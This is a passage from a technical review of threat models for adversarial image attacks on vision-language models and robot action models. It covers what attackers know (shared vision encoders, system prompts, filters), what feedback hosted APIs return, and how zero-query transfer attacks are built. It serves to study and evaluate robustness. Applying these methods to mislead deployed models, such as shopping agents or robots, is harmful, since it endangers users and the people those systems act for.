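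Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four axes: whether the attacker can query the victim before sending the final input, what a query returns, how well the attacker's data matches the victim's training data, and how much data the attacker has. The match can be absent, partial or complete, depending on how far the two distributions overlap in images or labels. The amount is sufficient if the attacker can train a useful model on it. The axes give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. In eight of those 12, the attacker has sufficient data but it matches the victim's only partly or not at all, a situation the researchers consider perhaps the most relevant in practice.

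An attacker who downloads a trained model benefits from the data used to train it, even if the attacker has no data. Suya and colleagues therefore set the data quantity to zero for such an attacker and take the data quality from the downloaded model's training data. Even a poorly matched surrogate can help. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), the victim is a large CLIP model that classifies images, and the surrogates are five networks trained by quite different methods on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The attack, which also queries the victim, worked better with more surrogates. All six models classified all 1,000 test images correctly, so the result applies to images on which the models already agree.

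The quality axis is hard to apply to a commercial VLM because its training data is secret, so the attacker can't tell how much of it overlaps with their own. Someone with a million photographs from the web may well hold many that the victim's developers also used. Suya and colleagues regard "no overlap" as the setting closest to services such as GPT-4, but "unknown" would be more accurate.

None of the three formats can describe an attacker who has downloaded the exact vision encoder that the victim uses and has nothing else, because they have no separate entries for the parts of the victim. In Biggio and Roli's tuple, $w$ would need a hat on one part and none on the rest. The grey-box set of Ye and colleagues contains the whole architecture and no parameters, whereas this attacker has some parameters and perhaps not the whole architecture. The axes of Suya and colleagues don't distinguish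 this attacker from one who holds a different encoder trained on the same images.

### A knowledge list for a VLM

A victim with a vision encoder $E$, a projector $P$ and a language model $G$ computes its reply as

$$y = h\big(G(P(E(\pi(x))),\; t_{\text{sys}},\; t_{\text{user}})\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the preprocessing, $t_{\text{sys}}$ the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), $t_{\text{user}}$ the user's question, and $h$ any filter or defence around the model. Some filters inspect the input instead of the reply, which the formula leaves out. Together with the training data $D$, an attacker's knowledge then has eight components:

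$$\kappa = (E, P, G, D, \pi, t_{\text{sys}}, t_{\text{user}}, h).$$

For each, an evaluator can state whether the attacker has the original, a substitute (marked with a hat in Biggio and Roli's notation) or nothing.

| Item | How an attacker could know it | What knowing it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder $E$ | A technical report names it, or an open VLM includes it | Gradients that show how each pixel changes the visual vectors |
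| Projector $P$ | Released weights; hard to guess, because developers train it for one pairing | Control over the visual tokens that the language model receives |
| Language model $G$ | Released weights, or the name of the public model that the developer fine-tuned | Together with $E$ and $P$, gradients of the reply itself, and so an attack aimed at an exact sentence |
| Training data $D$ | Documentation; tests for whether the model saw a given image | A home-made surrogate that resembles the victim more closely |
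| Preprocessing $\pi$ | Published code, or inference from replies | Perturbations that survive resizing, cropping and compression |
| System prompt $t_{\text{sys}}$ | Publication, a leak, or a guess from the product's purpose | Replies that fit the task and so lead to an action |
| User's question $t_{\text{user}}$ | The attacker types it, or the product always receives much the same one | An image optimised for one question instead of many |
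| Filters and defences $h$ | Documentation, published research, refusals | An attack optimised with the defence in place |

An attacker who learns that a service runs an unmodified open VLM can download $E$, $P$, $G$ and $\pi$ at once. The name of a model family can be enough to reveal the encoder. Zini and colleagues note that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model shares its vision encoder with the 3-billion-parameter one, so an attacker can compute the larger model's encoder gradients using the smaller one.

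Some victim models have no separate vision encoder. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) includes tests on two such models, Fuyu and Gemma4. Fuyu passes image patches into the token stream through a single linear map, and Gemma4 also maps patches directly into the language model's space. Against these models, a downloaded CLIP encoder is only a substitute for the visual path.

It is difficult for an attacker to find out what data a model was trained on. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) compares tests for whether a model saw a particular image in training. Guessing would be right half the time. A test based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, was right for 63 per cent of images with LLaVA-1.5 and 58 per cent with LLaMA Adapter v2. Knowing more about the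 data would help the attacker, since Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attacks can succeed much less often when the surrogate's training data does not overlap with the victim's.

An attacker can sometimes use the system prompt without having read it. *ADVEDM* found that older attacks produced invalid replies. An attacker who knows that the system drives a car can avoid these replies, because they can infer that the picture has to remain a road scene.

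An attacker who is assumed to know the user's question may also be assumed to know the image. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) study a merchant who alters the picture of an expensive product so that a shopping agent, which reads a screenshot and chooses where to click, buys it. The merchant optimises the picture using the user's instruction to buy the cheapest item. The optimisation also uses the page layout, because it targets the coordinates of the click. The merchant can't change the rest of the page or the competitors' pictures. Whenever the attacker can change only part of the image, the clean image $x$ becomes a ninth item on the list of what the attacker may be assumed to know. Qian and Kang acknowledge that this makes their setting stronger than one in which a merchant uploads a picture and waits.

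They also report that encoders trained to resist attack only partly lower the success rate, while verifying the agent's choice before it acts lowers the rate to below 10 per cent. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know whether the attacker optimised the picture with the verification step in place.

### One encoder, several labels

Attacks that use the victim's own vision encoder are the clearest case of partial knowledge. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, give the attacker the encoder's weights and the image, and call the setting "gray-box". The attack makes the encoder's patch vectors for the altered image point in a different direction from those for the original:

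$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \cos\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big).$$

The attack needs no projector, language model, question or reference answer. Mei and colleagues support this with a bound for victim models whose projector is a single matrix $W$. If the encoder's output changes by $\Delta z$, the visual tokens change by at least $\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z\|$. Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$, the least factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. As long as this factor is not zero, any change in the encoder's output reaches the language model, and the attacker doesn't have to know $W$.

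The bound does not show that the language model will answer differently, but there is experimental evidence that it does. Mei and colleagues report that, with perturbation budgets of at most 4/255, performance fell by 94.5 per cent on image captioning and by 75.7 per cent on visual question answering.

Their attack also relies on knowing which of the encoder's outputs VLMs use, which the encoder's weights don't show. CLIP produces one vector per patch and a class token, a single vector that summarises the image, and VLMs typically use only the patch vectors. Assuming equal-sized changes, Mei and colleagues calculate that a perturbation aimed at the class token affects the visual tokens at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as strongly as one aimed at the $n$ patch vectors. For 256 patches, that is 3/16. An attacker who has the encoder but doesn't know which outputs the projector uses could therefore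 lose most of the effect by targeting the class token.

*ADVEDM* uses the same label for an attacker who also has the text half of the encoder. The attack finds the patches to change by comparing each patch vector with the vector for the target object's name. The justification is that driving and robot systems use public encoders unchanged and fine-tune only the language model on private data. This assumption is weaker for VLMs with a jointly trained encoder, unless the developers publish the changed weights.

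Zini and colleagues give their attacker full access to the vision encoder and call this "white-box". They consider it realistic because the weights of many competitive VLMs are public. But when an open VLM's encoder weights are public, its language model weights usually are too. Their attacker could therefore obtain the whole model, but uses only the encoder to save computation. The encoder has between 1.6 and 18 per cent of the parameters in the four models they tested. Biggio and Roli would class this attacker as grey-box, because they group attackers who know the model but can't use it because optimising against it takes too much computation with those who don't know it. A threat model should therefore specify both what the attacker could obtain and what the attack uses.

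Zini and colleagues add that an attacker could use the images against any system with the same architecture or vision encoder. A shared encoder supports this claim, at least if the weights are unchanged, but a shared architecture alone doesn't, because encoders with the same design and different training produce different vectors.

Papers that describe their attacks as black-box also differ in what they assume about the attacker. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe a "zero-query black-box threat model" in which the attacker has no access to the victim's architecture, parameters, vision encoder or output probabilities, and works with a public model such as CLIP. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses the phrase "strict surrogate-only setting" and also rules out any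 feedback. Qian and Kang's abstract presents a white-box framework that also transfers to black-box models, while their threat model describes open surrogates plus a black-box service as "greybox".

| Work | Label | What the attacker holds of the victim | What else the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zini and colleagues | White-box | Vision encoder | The rest of the model is public too |
| Mei and colleagues | Grey-box | Vision encoder | Nothing about the task or question |
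| *ADVEDM*, main tests | Grey-box | Vision and text encoders | The general task |
| *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack*, perplexity test | Grey-box | No part of the model | Probabilities of the victim's tokens |
| Qian and Kang, commercial victims | Greybox and black-box | No part of the model | Open surrogates, page layout, user's instruction |
| *ADVEDM*, appendix | Black-box | No part of the model | Four public encoders |
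| Zhang and colleagues | Zero-query black-box | Officially no part of the model | A public CLIP model |

In the two *ADVEDM* rows, the removal attack's success rate fell from 76.8 per cent with the victims' own encoders to 57.7 per cent without them. But the perturbation budget also doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the victims changed from open models to commercial ones, and the optimisation method changed. The 19-point difference could therefore overstate or understate the value of knowing the encoder.

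### Hidden knowledge

The table includes the word "officially" because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, most studies of encoder-based attacks assume a victim whose encoder is the same as the surrogate's or very similar. They identify two requirements for such an attack to transfer: the perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder, and this change must persist through the projector and language model and alter the reply. When surrogate and victim share an encoder, the attacker meets the first requirement while building the image, apart from differences in preprocessing.

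This happens in their own evaluation, where the surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, is also the encoder of two victims, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. The attacker in the threat model doesn't know this or deliberately use it, so the stated assumptions may be literally true, but for these two victims the attacker has $E$, not $\hat{E}$. An average over all victims combines both situations, so the victims whose encoders differ from the surrogate give a better estimate of the risk to a system with an unrelated encoder.

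A shared encoder still leaves a lot unknown. Zhang and colleagues identified the 20 per cent of image patches that mattered most to LLaVA-1.5 when it generated a reply, and the 20 per cent that mattered most to the large CLIP encoder on its own. They divided the number of patches in both groups by the number in at least one, and the average was 0.112. Two random selections of this size would give about $0.04/0.36 \approx 0.111$, so by this measure the encoder provided almost no information about which parts of the picture the whole model would use.

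Tuning an attack's settings can also give the attacker undisclosed knowledge of the victim. The number of steps, the weights of the loss terms and the choice of surrogates all affect the success rate, and a researcher who picks the values that work best on the victim has used the victim's feedback. Suppose 20 settings all have a true success rate of 30 per cent, and the researcher tries each on a fresh sample of 100 images. The best of the 20 will show about 39 per cent on average, by luck. The trials also took 2,000 queries, which are missing from the budget if the paper describes the attack as zero-query.

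*ADVEDM* includes a comparison of this kind. It tests several perturbation budgets on 100 photographs, averages the results over the five victims, and concludes that 8/255 is the best compromise. An attacker would need to see the victims' replies to make this comparison. The value is also a common default, so the test may not have influenced the choice, but a reader can't tell. Researchers can avoid this problem by tuning every setting on a spare surrogate and sending only the final images to the victim.

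Evaluators should scrutinise helper models in the same way. The attack of Zhang and colleagues starts with a caption of the clean image, which they suggest generating with GPT-4o, and concentrates the perturbation on the regions that the caption describes. If GPT-4o were also the victim, requesting the caption would count as a query. They report that changing the captioner makes almost no difference, so an evaluator can keep the zero-query claim accurate by using a captioner other than the victim.

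### Why zero knowledge is never zero

Biggio and Roli call their black-box case "zero-knowledge" but argue that the term should not be taken literally. An attacker knows what the victim is for, and therefore roughly what kind of data its developers used. For example, a network that distinguishes between animals must have learned from pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes can have an effect. If a malware detector analyses what a program does when it runs, inserting code that never runs will change nothing, and the detector's responses will provide no information.

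The argument applies even more strongly to a VLM. Before any research, the attacker knows that the victim takes pixels and text and returns text. The attacker can also reasonably guess that the victim was trained on captioned images from the web, perhaps through a model similar to CLIP.

Biggio and Roli's black-box tuple differs from their grey-box tuple with an unknown algorithm only in the hat on $\mathcal{X}$, the features. But Biggio and Roli observe that someone who attacks an image network knows the features, because these are the pixels. Removing the hat for image models makes the two tuples identical. Hidden preprocessing restores a little of the difference, since the attacker knows the pixels of the uploaded image but not those that reach the encoder.

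The black-box label is still useful, because it marks whether the attacker can calculate the victim's response before sending anything. For a small perturbation, the victim's loss $L_v$ (on the correct answer, if the goal is any wrong reply) changes approximately as

$$L_v(x+\delta) \approx L_v(x) + \nabla L_v(x) \cdot \delta .$$

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* explains that a perturbation built on a surrogate transfers when it also raises the victim's loss, which in this approximation means the last term is positive. A white-box attacker can compute that term, but a black-box attacker, even one who knows the task and the likely training data, has to infer it from surrogates or from the victim's replies. An attacker who shares the victim's encoder can calculate how far the visual vectors will move but not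 whether the reply will change.

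## What the attacker sees after a query

When a query returns a reply, the attacker can see whether the reply changed. Some interfaces also show how close it came to changing, which the attacker most needs to know while the attack is still failing. Papers don't always specify which kind of feedback the attacker gets. For example, Ye and colleagues define the attacker's black-box knowledge as a set of inputs paired with the victim's outputs, but don't specify whether an output is a sentence or a list of probabilities.

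### Feedback as a function of the victim's output

Let $p_i$ be the list of probabilities that the language model gives to all possible tokens at position $i$ of the reply, after the tokens it has already produced, and let $y_i$ be the token that the decoding rule picks. For a reply of $n$ tokens, the victim's internal output is

$$z = (p_1, y_1, \dots, p_n, y_n),$$

and the feedback is $o = \phi(z)$, where $\phi$ describes what the interface passes on. It may pass on every probability (all token scores), the text with the log-probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens at each position, the text alone, a label such as "refused", an action, or nothing.

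Feedback $\phi_a$ is at least as informative as feedback $\phi_b$ if the attacker can compute $\phi_b(z)$ from $\phi_a(z)$. An attacker who receives all the scores can keep only the top few or only the text. An attacker who knows how the system turns text into labels can also compute the label. By this test, the forms are ordered from most to least informative, except that actions and labels have no fixed order. A robot's action can consist of several numbers and so carry more information than a label, but it may not show whether the model refused.

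More informative feedback can't weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can ignore the extra information. But published attacks that use more feedback can still be weaker than those that use less. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack on image classifiers designed for the top few scores, although commercial services often return these. They adapted a stronger method to this setting and ran targeted attacks of up to 100,000 queries against a victim that returned the confidence of its top label. Their version beat the earlier attack, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better still. An evaluator whose victim returns scores should therefore also run attacks that ignore them.

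### Which loss each form permits

Suppose the attacker wants the reply $y^\star = (y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_n)$. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole reply:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i^\star \mid x+\delta,\, t,\, y_1^\star, \dots, y_{i-1}^\star).$$

Each term of the loss assumes that the reply has matched the target up to that point. An interface normally returns scores for each position in the reply the model wrote, so after the first token that differs from the target, the scores depend on the wrong text. Even an attacker who sees every score can therefore compute the loss only up to and including that token's position, unless the interface lets the caller supply the start of the reply.

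| Feedback | Exact from one query | Only through a stand-in | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All token scores | Cross-entropy up to the first wrong token, or in full if the caller can supply the start of the reply | Otherwise, the later terms | – |
| Top $k$ log-probabilities | The same, as long as the target tokens are among the top $k$ | Loss on a token outside the list, which has a known upper bound on its probability | Exact loss on that token |
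| Text | Whether the attack succeeded; any similarity between texts | Cross-entropy, replaced by similarity to the target text | Cross-entropy itself |
| Label or refusal | Whether the label is the one the attacker wants | Closeness to success, from the labels of many varied inputs | Cross-entropy; similarity between texts |
| Action | Squared distance to a target action | Cross-entropy of the action tokens, replaced by that distance | Cross-entropy itself |
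| Nothing | – | The victim's loss, replaced by a surrogate's | Any loss of the victim |

Measures that stand in for the text output can be very coarse. *Steal the Patch Size* used GPT-4.1 to decide whether a caption described the true category, the target category, both or neither, and counted an attack as successful only if the caption described the target category alone. These four labels are enough to count successes, but an attacker who used them as a loss would get no signal from most small changes to the image, because the label would stay the same.

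### A three-token answer

A driving model, for example, answers the question "What should the car do?" in three one-word tokens. The attacker wants it to answer "turn left now". The model uses greedy decoding and answers "turn right now" for two altered images, A and B. Its probabilities for the relevant tokens are as follows.

| Token | After the words | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn | (start) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
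| right | turn | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| left | turn | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| now | turn right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| now | turn left | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The exact loss is $-\ln(0.90 \times 0.20 \times 0.50) \approx 2.41$ for image A and 2.00 for image B, so B is the better starting point for the next attempt.

An attacker who receives all the scores sees 0.90 for "turn" and, for "left", 0.20 with image A and 0.30 with the other image. The attacker does not see the 0.50 for the third term, because the model never wrote "turn left" and so never scored what follows it. Substituting the 0.80 from the other branch gives an incorrect loss of 1.94 for image A. The first two terms are enough to rank the images here only because the third is the same for both.

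With $k = 2$, the attacker still sees the probability of "left". With $k = 1$, the attacker sees only that the probability of "right" fell from 0.70 to 0.60, so the probability of "left" is at most 0.30 in image A and 0.40 in image B. This bound moved in the correct direction, but it would have done the same if the lost probability had gone to "around".

An attacker who receives only text gets the same sentence for both images. If the stand-in score is the share of words that match the target, it is two thirds for both, which is high for a reply that sends the car the wrong way. Suppose instead that the car converts the text into a steering angle of 20 degrees to the right, and the attacker wants 20 degrees to the left. The squared error is then 1,600 for both images. A label such as "valid manoeuvre" would also be the same for both.

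If the victim samples its replies, an attacker can learn more from the text by repeating queries. "Turn left now" appears with probability 0.09 for image A and 0.135 for image B, and the attacker can estimate both figures from repeated replies. The difference is twice its standard error after about 390 queries per image. Sampling therefore lets an attacker recover some of the missing scores, though this takes many queries. The "not at all" in the text row applies only to single queries and greedy decoding.

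### Next-token scores from medical models

The ICML 2026 study *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* assumes the attacker gets relatively detailed feedback. The attacker cannot access the model's weights but receives next-token scores after each query. The attack targets two medical VLMs, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, and a general one, Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B. The models answer multiple-choice questions from the MedXpertQA benchmark about images that include radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms.

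Multiple choice removes the problem with later tokens, because the answer can be a single letter and all the relevant probabilities then sit at one position. A natural loss for changing the answer is the margin

$$m = \log p_1(c_{\text{true}}) - \max_{c \ne c_{\text{true}}} \log p_1(c),$$

where $c$ runs over the answer letters. If the model always picks the most likely letter, the answer flips when $m$ falls below zero, and $m$ shows the attacker how much is left to do.

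The attack uses the scores to estimate which changes help, and it favours low-frequency changes, which vary smoothly across the image. Under fixed perturbation budgets, it changed the answer on more than 40 per cent of the questions the model first answered correctly. It worked better when it could alter colours than when it could alter only brightness. The study attributes this difference to the attacker having fewer values to vary when only brightness can change.

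The study concludes that keeping the weights secret is not enough to make a clinical system robust, and it recommends monitoring the signals that a deployed model exposes. The results support this for systems that return scores, but they are much weaker evidence for a hospital system that shows users only the chosen answer. Some correct answers may also have been guesses that the model preferred by a small margin and that any disturbance would flip. A control with random changes of the same size would show how many.

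*When Background Matters* (2026) attacks medical VLMs without any feedback from them. It reports misdirection rates of 0.71 to 0.80 against InternVL-8B, QwenVL-7B and BioMedLlama-Vision. These rates are higher than 40 per cent, but the victim models and the success test differ, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback is useless.

### One attack written for two interfaces

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and returns movements for a robot. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, formulate one attack on such models for two kinds of feedback. The attacker puts a patch $r$ in the camera's view and wants the robot to carry out a fixed target action $a^\star$, such as staying still. The same patch has to work in many scenes, so the loss is an average over $B$ camera frames:

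$$L(r) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_i w_i \, L_i\big(y_{b,i}(r),\, a_i^\star\big).$$

Here $i$ runs over the parts of the action, and $y_{b,i}(r)$ is what the attacker sees of part $i$ in frame $b$. The weights $w_i$ are 1.0 for translation, 0.5 for rotation and 0.2 for the gripper. The white-box attacker sees the scores of the action tokens. The black-box attacker sends frames and instructions to the model and gets back only the predicted action $a_{b,i}$. Each uses the loss that its feedback permits:

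$$L_i = -\log p_{b,i}(a_i^\star) \;\; \text{(white-box)}, \qquad L_i = (a_{b,i} - a_i^\star)^2 \;\; \text{(black-box)}.$$

Squared error works better for movements than word matching does for sentences, because a movement that is numerically close to the target is also physically close to it. Still, a change to the patch can lower the squared error without lowering the cross-entropy, or the reverse. Suppose a movement comes in numbered steps, the target is step 100, and the model picks step 103, which has probability 0.5, while the target has 0.1. If a change to the patch shifts that 0.5 to step 101, the squared error drops from 9 to 1 and the cross-entropy stays at 2.30. If the target's probability instead rises to 0.4 and step 103 keeps its 0.5, the cross-entropy drops to 0.92 but the squared error stays at 9, so the black-box attacker would miss this progress.

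Han and colleagues tested the attack on two VLAs in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot tasks. The table gives the average share of tasks that failed across four task groups, using patches made in the simulation setting for OpenVLA. TMA-NES is an older attack that they adapted to black-box feedback.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Harmless patch | 39.5% | 20.8% |
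| TMA-NES, black-box | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Han and colleagues, black-box | 86.0% | 100% |
| Han and colleagues, white-box | 100% | 100% |

The reported attack success rates are failure rates, although the attack's formal goal is a particular action and a robot can fail in many other ways. A harmless patch raises OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 percentage points, and TMA-NES adds fewer than 3 more. On the longest tasks, 67 per cent of runs fail with the harmless patch, against 80 per cent with the black-box attack. Attack precision, a separate measure of the share of steps that match the target action, is closer to the formal goal.

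The black-box attack on OpenVLA loses the token scores and also has to estimate its gradients from queries, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributes to the drop from 100 to 86 per cent. A third version that received token scores but still estimated its gradients would separate the two effects.

The black-box attack also requires many queries. It makes 100 updates with 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries per patch. The true count may be higher, because the attack renders each candidate patch into a batch of frames. If one "query" means one candidate, the batch size of 16 used in the timing tests would bring the total to about 3.3 million images.

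This attacker also receives the model's predicted action as exact numbers. A person watching the robot would see only the executed movement and would have to measure it. That movement may also differ from the prediction because of the controller, friction or a collision. A threat model with action feedback should therefore specify whether the attacker sees the predicted action or the executed movement.

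### What hosted models return

In commercial systems, the provider decides what $\phi$ passes on. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (version of 25 November 2026) instructs developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering. Developers can switch reasoning off in some models by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer this setting, so an attacker can get no log-probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so an attacker may be able to get top-$k$ feedback from them. OpenAI's interface returns at most 20 alternatives per position, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more.

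A permitted request for log-probabilities can still fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that ran until March 2026, users reported tests of earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 returned the log-probability of the token it had written but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives, while GPT-5.1 returned as many as five. GPT-5.4 at first failed in the same way as GPT-5.2 but later accepted a request for 20 alternatives, which still failed on GPT-5.4-mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a user received empty lists after also requiring a fixed format for the reply. These are individual users' tests, but they show that an evaluator should check what the victim returns before designing an attack around it.

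In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for log-probabilities. A reply, online by December 2025, confirmed that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. This doesn't show what Google's own interface returns.

OpenAI's models hide their reasoning by default and can return a summary. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users of models such as o3 and o4-mini see the reasoning only in summarised form. For GPT-5, the caller has to request the summary, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in a forum answer in *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?* The GPT-6 guide lists no change to this among its new features. The caller's organisation must also be verified, according to a reply in *O3 model in API often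 omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, which adds that o3 sometimes leaves the summary out anyway. Developers who run OpenAI's open-weight text model gpt-oss can read its raw chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

Hidden reasoning would make the exact loss hard to compute even if the provider returned scores for the final answer. If $r$ is the reasoning text, the probability of an answer is

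$$P(y \mid x,t) = \sum_r P(r \mid x,t)\, P(y \mid x,t,r).$$

The scores from one query would describe only the last factor, for a single $r$. If the reasoning has already settled on "right", the model may give the word "right" a probability close to 1, even if half of all runs would end with "left".

An attacker can avoid this by switching reasoning off where possible, but that changes the victim model. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so an attack tuned on its log-probabilities with reasoning off must be retested with reasoning on to show that it works against the model as most customers use it.

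### Victims that change between queries

An attack that compares two images by the victim model's feedback assumes that any difference in feedback comes from the images. This holds if the model is a fixed function, but hosted models violate the assumption in several ways.

Sampling is the most common reason that the same image gets different feedback from one query to the next. An attacker who keeps the image with the best feedback will often keep one that was only lucky, just as the best-scoring of 20 equally good settings looks better than it is. The evaluator should therefore send every final image again several times and report the share of these new queries that succeed. With 100 repeats, a success rate near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Evaluators can't always avoid sampling by using greedy decoding, because the GPT-6 models do not accept the temperature setting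 while they reason.

Filters cause a different problem. A filter on the input or output can replace the model's reply with a standard refusal, and then

$$o = \begin{cases} \phi(z) & \text{if the filter lets the request and reply through,} \\ \text{refusal} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When a filter refuses a query, the feedback doesn't show the attacker how the model responded to the image. The loss jumps at the boundary between refused and answered queries. An attack that uses text similarity may optimise for avoiding the filter rather than misleading the model, and a test that accepts any wrong reply may count refusals as successes.

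OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, in its version of 5 September 2026, describes classifiers for cyber and biological misuse that run while the model is generating its reply. They can block a request or pause the output for several seconds, and they sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Because a pause gives the attacker feedback, the threat model should state whether the attacker can measure response times. Evaluators should also record refusals as a separate outcome and send the clean images through the same filters. The filter counts as part of the victim when the evaluation covers the whole product, but a high refusal rate doesn't show whether the model alone is robust.

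The victim can also change during the attack. At one query per second, the 204,800 queries in the attack by Han and colleagues would take 57 hours, and many evaluations last for weeks. OpenAI describes the safeguards around GPT-5.6 as "continuously evolving", so the filter can change even if the model's parameters don't. The interface can change too. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, users found that one type of reasoning summary had started returning empty on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and a reply confirmed the fault. An attack that relied on those summaries would have lost its feedback.

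A model's name doesn't always identify a version. OpenAI sends requests for "gpt-5.6" to gpt-5.6-sol, and it could point the shorter name elsewhere later. Some older models have a date in their names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but the default snapshot in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does not. The caller can't tell from an undated name alone whether the provider has replaced the model behind it.

An evaluator can record the full model name, the date and time of each query, and all settings, including reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists announced changes by date, which helps explain a sudden shift in the results. To detect unannounced changes, the evaluator can send a fixed set of reference images before, during and after the attack. If the success rate on a reference image moves from 20 to 40 per cent, with 100 repeats each time, the change is about three times its standard error and probably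 not due to sampling. The evaluator should then analyse the queries before and after the change separately.

Even with records, nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model after it is shut down. OpenAI, for example, set shutdown dates of 23 July 2026 for gpt-5.1-chat-latest and 10 August 2026 for gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Researchers who want others to check their results should therefore also run the attack on an open-weight victim model, limiting the feedback to the kind the hosted model returned.

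## Attacks built without querying the victim

An attacker who gets no feedback while building the image can't optimise the victim's loss and needs a substitute. Most current attacks use a second picture, the target image $x_{\text{tar}}$, which shows what the victim should report. With $M$ surrogate encoders $\hat{E}_1, \dots, \hat{E}_M$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(\hat{E}_m(x+\delta),\, \hat{E}_m(x_{\text{tar}})\big).$$

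Each surrogate turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding. If $x$ shows a dog and $x_{\text{tar}}$ shows a street market, the attacker wants a picture that a person still sees as the dog but whose embeddings are close to those of the market. The attack succeeds if the victim then describes a market. The formula doesn't include the victim, a prompt or a reply, so the attacker can compute the picture offline and send it to the victim once.

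A zero-query threat model turns this into a condition on how the perturbation comes about. If $\lambda$ stands for the attack's settings, such as the number of steps, then

$$\delta = A(x,\, x_{\text{tar}},\, \hat{E}_1, \dots, \hat{E}_M,\, \lambda),$$

and neither the procedure $A$ nor any of its inputs may depend on the victim's replies. This is easy to check for the procedure and easy to forget for the choice of surrogates and settings.

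### The assumption of shared representations

The objective helps only if a change that moves the picture towards the target in the surrogates does the same in the victim. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that this happens because VLMs share certain semantics. They average over several surrogates because a change that works on all of them is more likely to use what those models have in common.

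The assumption fails if the optimisation finds a shortcut that exists only in the surrogates. Li and colleagues saw this when they matched the whole altered image to the whole target image, which gave the highest similarity of all their variants but the lowest success rate against commercial models. A high objective value is therefore weak evidence that an attack will transfer.

Transfer also fails if the victim represents images differently from the surrogates. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built attack images on one encoder at a time and scored how well the effect carried over to nine others. Images built on one small CLIP encoder scored 0.55 on another CLIP encoder but only 0.09 on the largest DINOv2 encoder, which was trained on images without captions. Transfer isn't symmetric, and scores were 0.41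 from the smallest DINOv2 encoder to a CLIP encoder but 0.21 in the other direction.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured the similarity of representations directly. They passed 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP surrogates and two open VLMs and compared the results by centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' vectors for the same pictures, one picture per row and with column means subtracted, then

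$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two models arrange the pictures identically up to rotation and scale. Surrogate and victim were most alike in late layers before the last one, which suggests that attacks using only the final layer miss some of the common ground. However, CKA compares models on ordinary photographs. Two models can agree on all of those and still respond differently to a perturbation that no photograph contains.

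Even if the attack affects the victim's encoder as intended, the language model may rely on other parts of the image. Zhang and colleagues, whose *Grounding-Driven Attack* splits transfer into these two steps, found little overlap between the patches that matter most to different encoders. For SigLIP and a CLIP encoder, the overlap of the top fifth of patches was 0.095, slightly below chance. The patches most relevant to a caption of the image overlapped more with those LLaVA used (0.223), so the attack concentrates on them.

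### From AttackVLM to M-Attack

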